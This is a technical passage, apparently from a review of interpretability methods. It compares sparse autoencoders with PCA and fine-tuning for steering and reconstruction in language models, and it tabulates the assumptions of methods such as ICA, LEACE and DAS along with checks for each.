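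Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted this result in *Steering LLMs?*, finding that SAE latents can steer much better. They matched latents to topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept up to 50 matches per forum, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On Gemma 2 9B, latents from several forums came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored about 0.6 in AxBench, but prompting remained ahead.

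The SAEs came from the same public collection that Wu and colleagues used, so the improvement came mainly from choosing, labelling and tuning the latents. The task was also easier in one respect, because Jørgensen and Hansen looked for concepts that their latents represented well, while AxBench fixed the concepts in advance. Using sparser SAEs had little effect on steering.

### Reconstruction with the same number of coefficients

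An SAE with 64 active latents and PCA with 64 components both describe an activation vector with 64 numbers. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that comparing their total explained variance can be misleading. In the middle layers of the models they studied, a few extremely large values put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance along the first principal component. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside that component unexplained.

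They therefore compared errors outside the first component. "Fixed PCA" uses the next 64 components for every token, while "adaptive PCA" picks the 64 components with the largest values for each token. The table shows the percentage of variance left unexplained:

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5 | 36.2 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.3 | 42.6 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3 | 58.5 | 24.7 |
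| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.5 | 47.2 | 31.6 |

Adaptive PCA has the same perpendicular axes as fixed PCA, so its advantage over fixed PCA comes entirely from choosing components separately for each token. Across the nine models tested, this closed 23 to 57 percent of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made the same comparison on vectors that describe places on Earth. With 16 coefficients, choosing components separately for each place closed 67 percent of the gap on one dataset and 50 percent on another.

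The rest of the gap comes from the learned dictionary, but not necessarily from the angles between its directions. Delisle and Tan's SAEs had four times as many directions as dimensions, and training adapted those directions to sparse descriptions. Codes with the same number of coefficients can also carry different amounts of information. For GPT-2, recording which 64 of 3,072 latents are active takes about seven bits per coefficient, compared with five for adaptive PCA and none for fixed PCA.

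PCA and SAEs can also be used together. Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component, trained an SAE on what was left, and added the component back to the reconstruction. This cut the error outside that component by 34 percent in Qwen and by 1 to 5 percent in the other models. Much of the gain remained when they reduced the number of active latents to keep the total at 64.

Removing the first component also changed which latents looked important. In Pythia 1.4B, editing five of the 50 most important latents never changed the model's preferred verb with the ordinary SAE, but it did in 37.5 percent of cases once the component was removed. In Gemma 2 2B, where that component is less dominant, the success rate was about 64 percent either way. The component therefore probably doesn't explain why SAEs scored poorly on Gemma in *MIB* and AxBench.

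### What varying orthogonality alone would require

None of these benchmarks varies orthogonality while keeping supervision, sparsity and the number of directions fixed. OrtSAE comes closest, but its dictionary is overcomplete, so it can't be fully orthogonal. The method for ranking units can also determine the result of a comparison. Arora and colleagues, for example, closed the gap between neuron and SAE circuits by changing how they estimated each unit's effect.

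The 60-degree pair shows why adaptive PCA is not a sufficient control. Suppose every input contains exactly one of the two features, with positive and negative values equally likely, and we may use one coefficient per input. The first principal component lies 30 degrees from both features and loses 25 percent of their squared length. Choosing a component for each input doesn't help, because the first is the better choice for both features. The best perpendicular axes each lie 15 degrees from one feature, on the side away from the other, and lose only 6.7 percent. Free directions lose nothing. So dropping the requirement that the axes be perpendicular accounts for only 6.7 points of the 25-point gap between adaptive PCA and free directions, and fitting the axes to sparse data accounts for the rest.

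To test the effect of orthogonality fairly, researchers could train two dictionaries with one direction per dimension, using the same data, sparsity and encoder, and force only one to be orthogonal. A third dictionary with more directions would show the effect of size. Researchers could evaluate all three on *MIB* with the same selection method.

### Assumptions, failures and checks

The table lists the main methods and a way to test each one's assumptions. A method can pass its test and still be wrong in other ways.

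| Method | What it assumes | What it recovers if that holds | How it fails | A check that can reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular feature directions; uncorrelated values with unequal variances | Feature directions | Blends features, or returns arbitrary axes when variances tie | See whether inputs that differ in one known feature vary along several components |
| SVD of weights | The matrix reads and writes along perpendicular directions, with unequal strengths | Pairs of input and output directions | Gives different blends of the same features in different matrices | Compare singular vectors across matrices that use the same feature |
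| ICA | Independent, non-normal values; no more features than dimensions | Feature directions at any angle | Mixes correlated features | Test whether the component values are still dependent |
| Linear probe | A flat boundary separates the classes | A reading vector | Changes other features when used for steering | Measure other features after adding the vector |
| Difference of means | Other features are equally common in both classes | A feature direction | Includes features that occur with the target | Balance the other features and recompute |
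| INLP | Removing probe weights removes only the target | Activations without the target | Removes other features and too many dimensions | Compare with erasing only the differences between class means |
| LEACE | Other features are uncorrelated with the target | Activations with only the target removed | Changes correlated features | Measure those features before and after erasure |
| DAS | Each variable has its own perpendicular subspace | A subspace for clean swaps | Swaps change other variables | Test the other variables after each swap, as RAVEL does |
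| SAE | Few active features, which the encoder can separate | Feature directions at any angle | Splits, absorbs, combines or mixes features | Test latents on every labelled example, and compare seeds and dictionary sizes |
| SAE with an orthogonality penalty | Overlap between latents is mostly an error | Latents with less absorption | Pushes apart directions that really overlap | Train on synthetic features with known overlaps |
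| Block-sparse dictionary | Few active features, each filling a small subspace | Whole planes and curves | Puts several features in one block | Vary one known feature and see which others share its block |
| MLP neurons | Each neuron has one main job | Units that the layer's nonlinearity acts on | One neuron has several jobs, or one job needs many neurons | Predict activations from descriptions, including weak ones |
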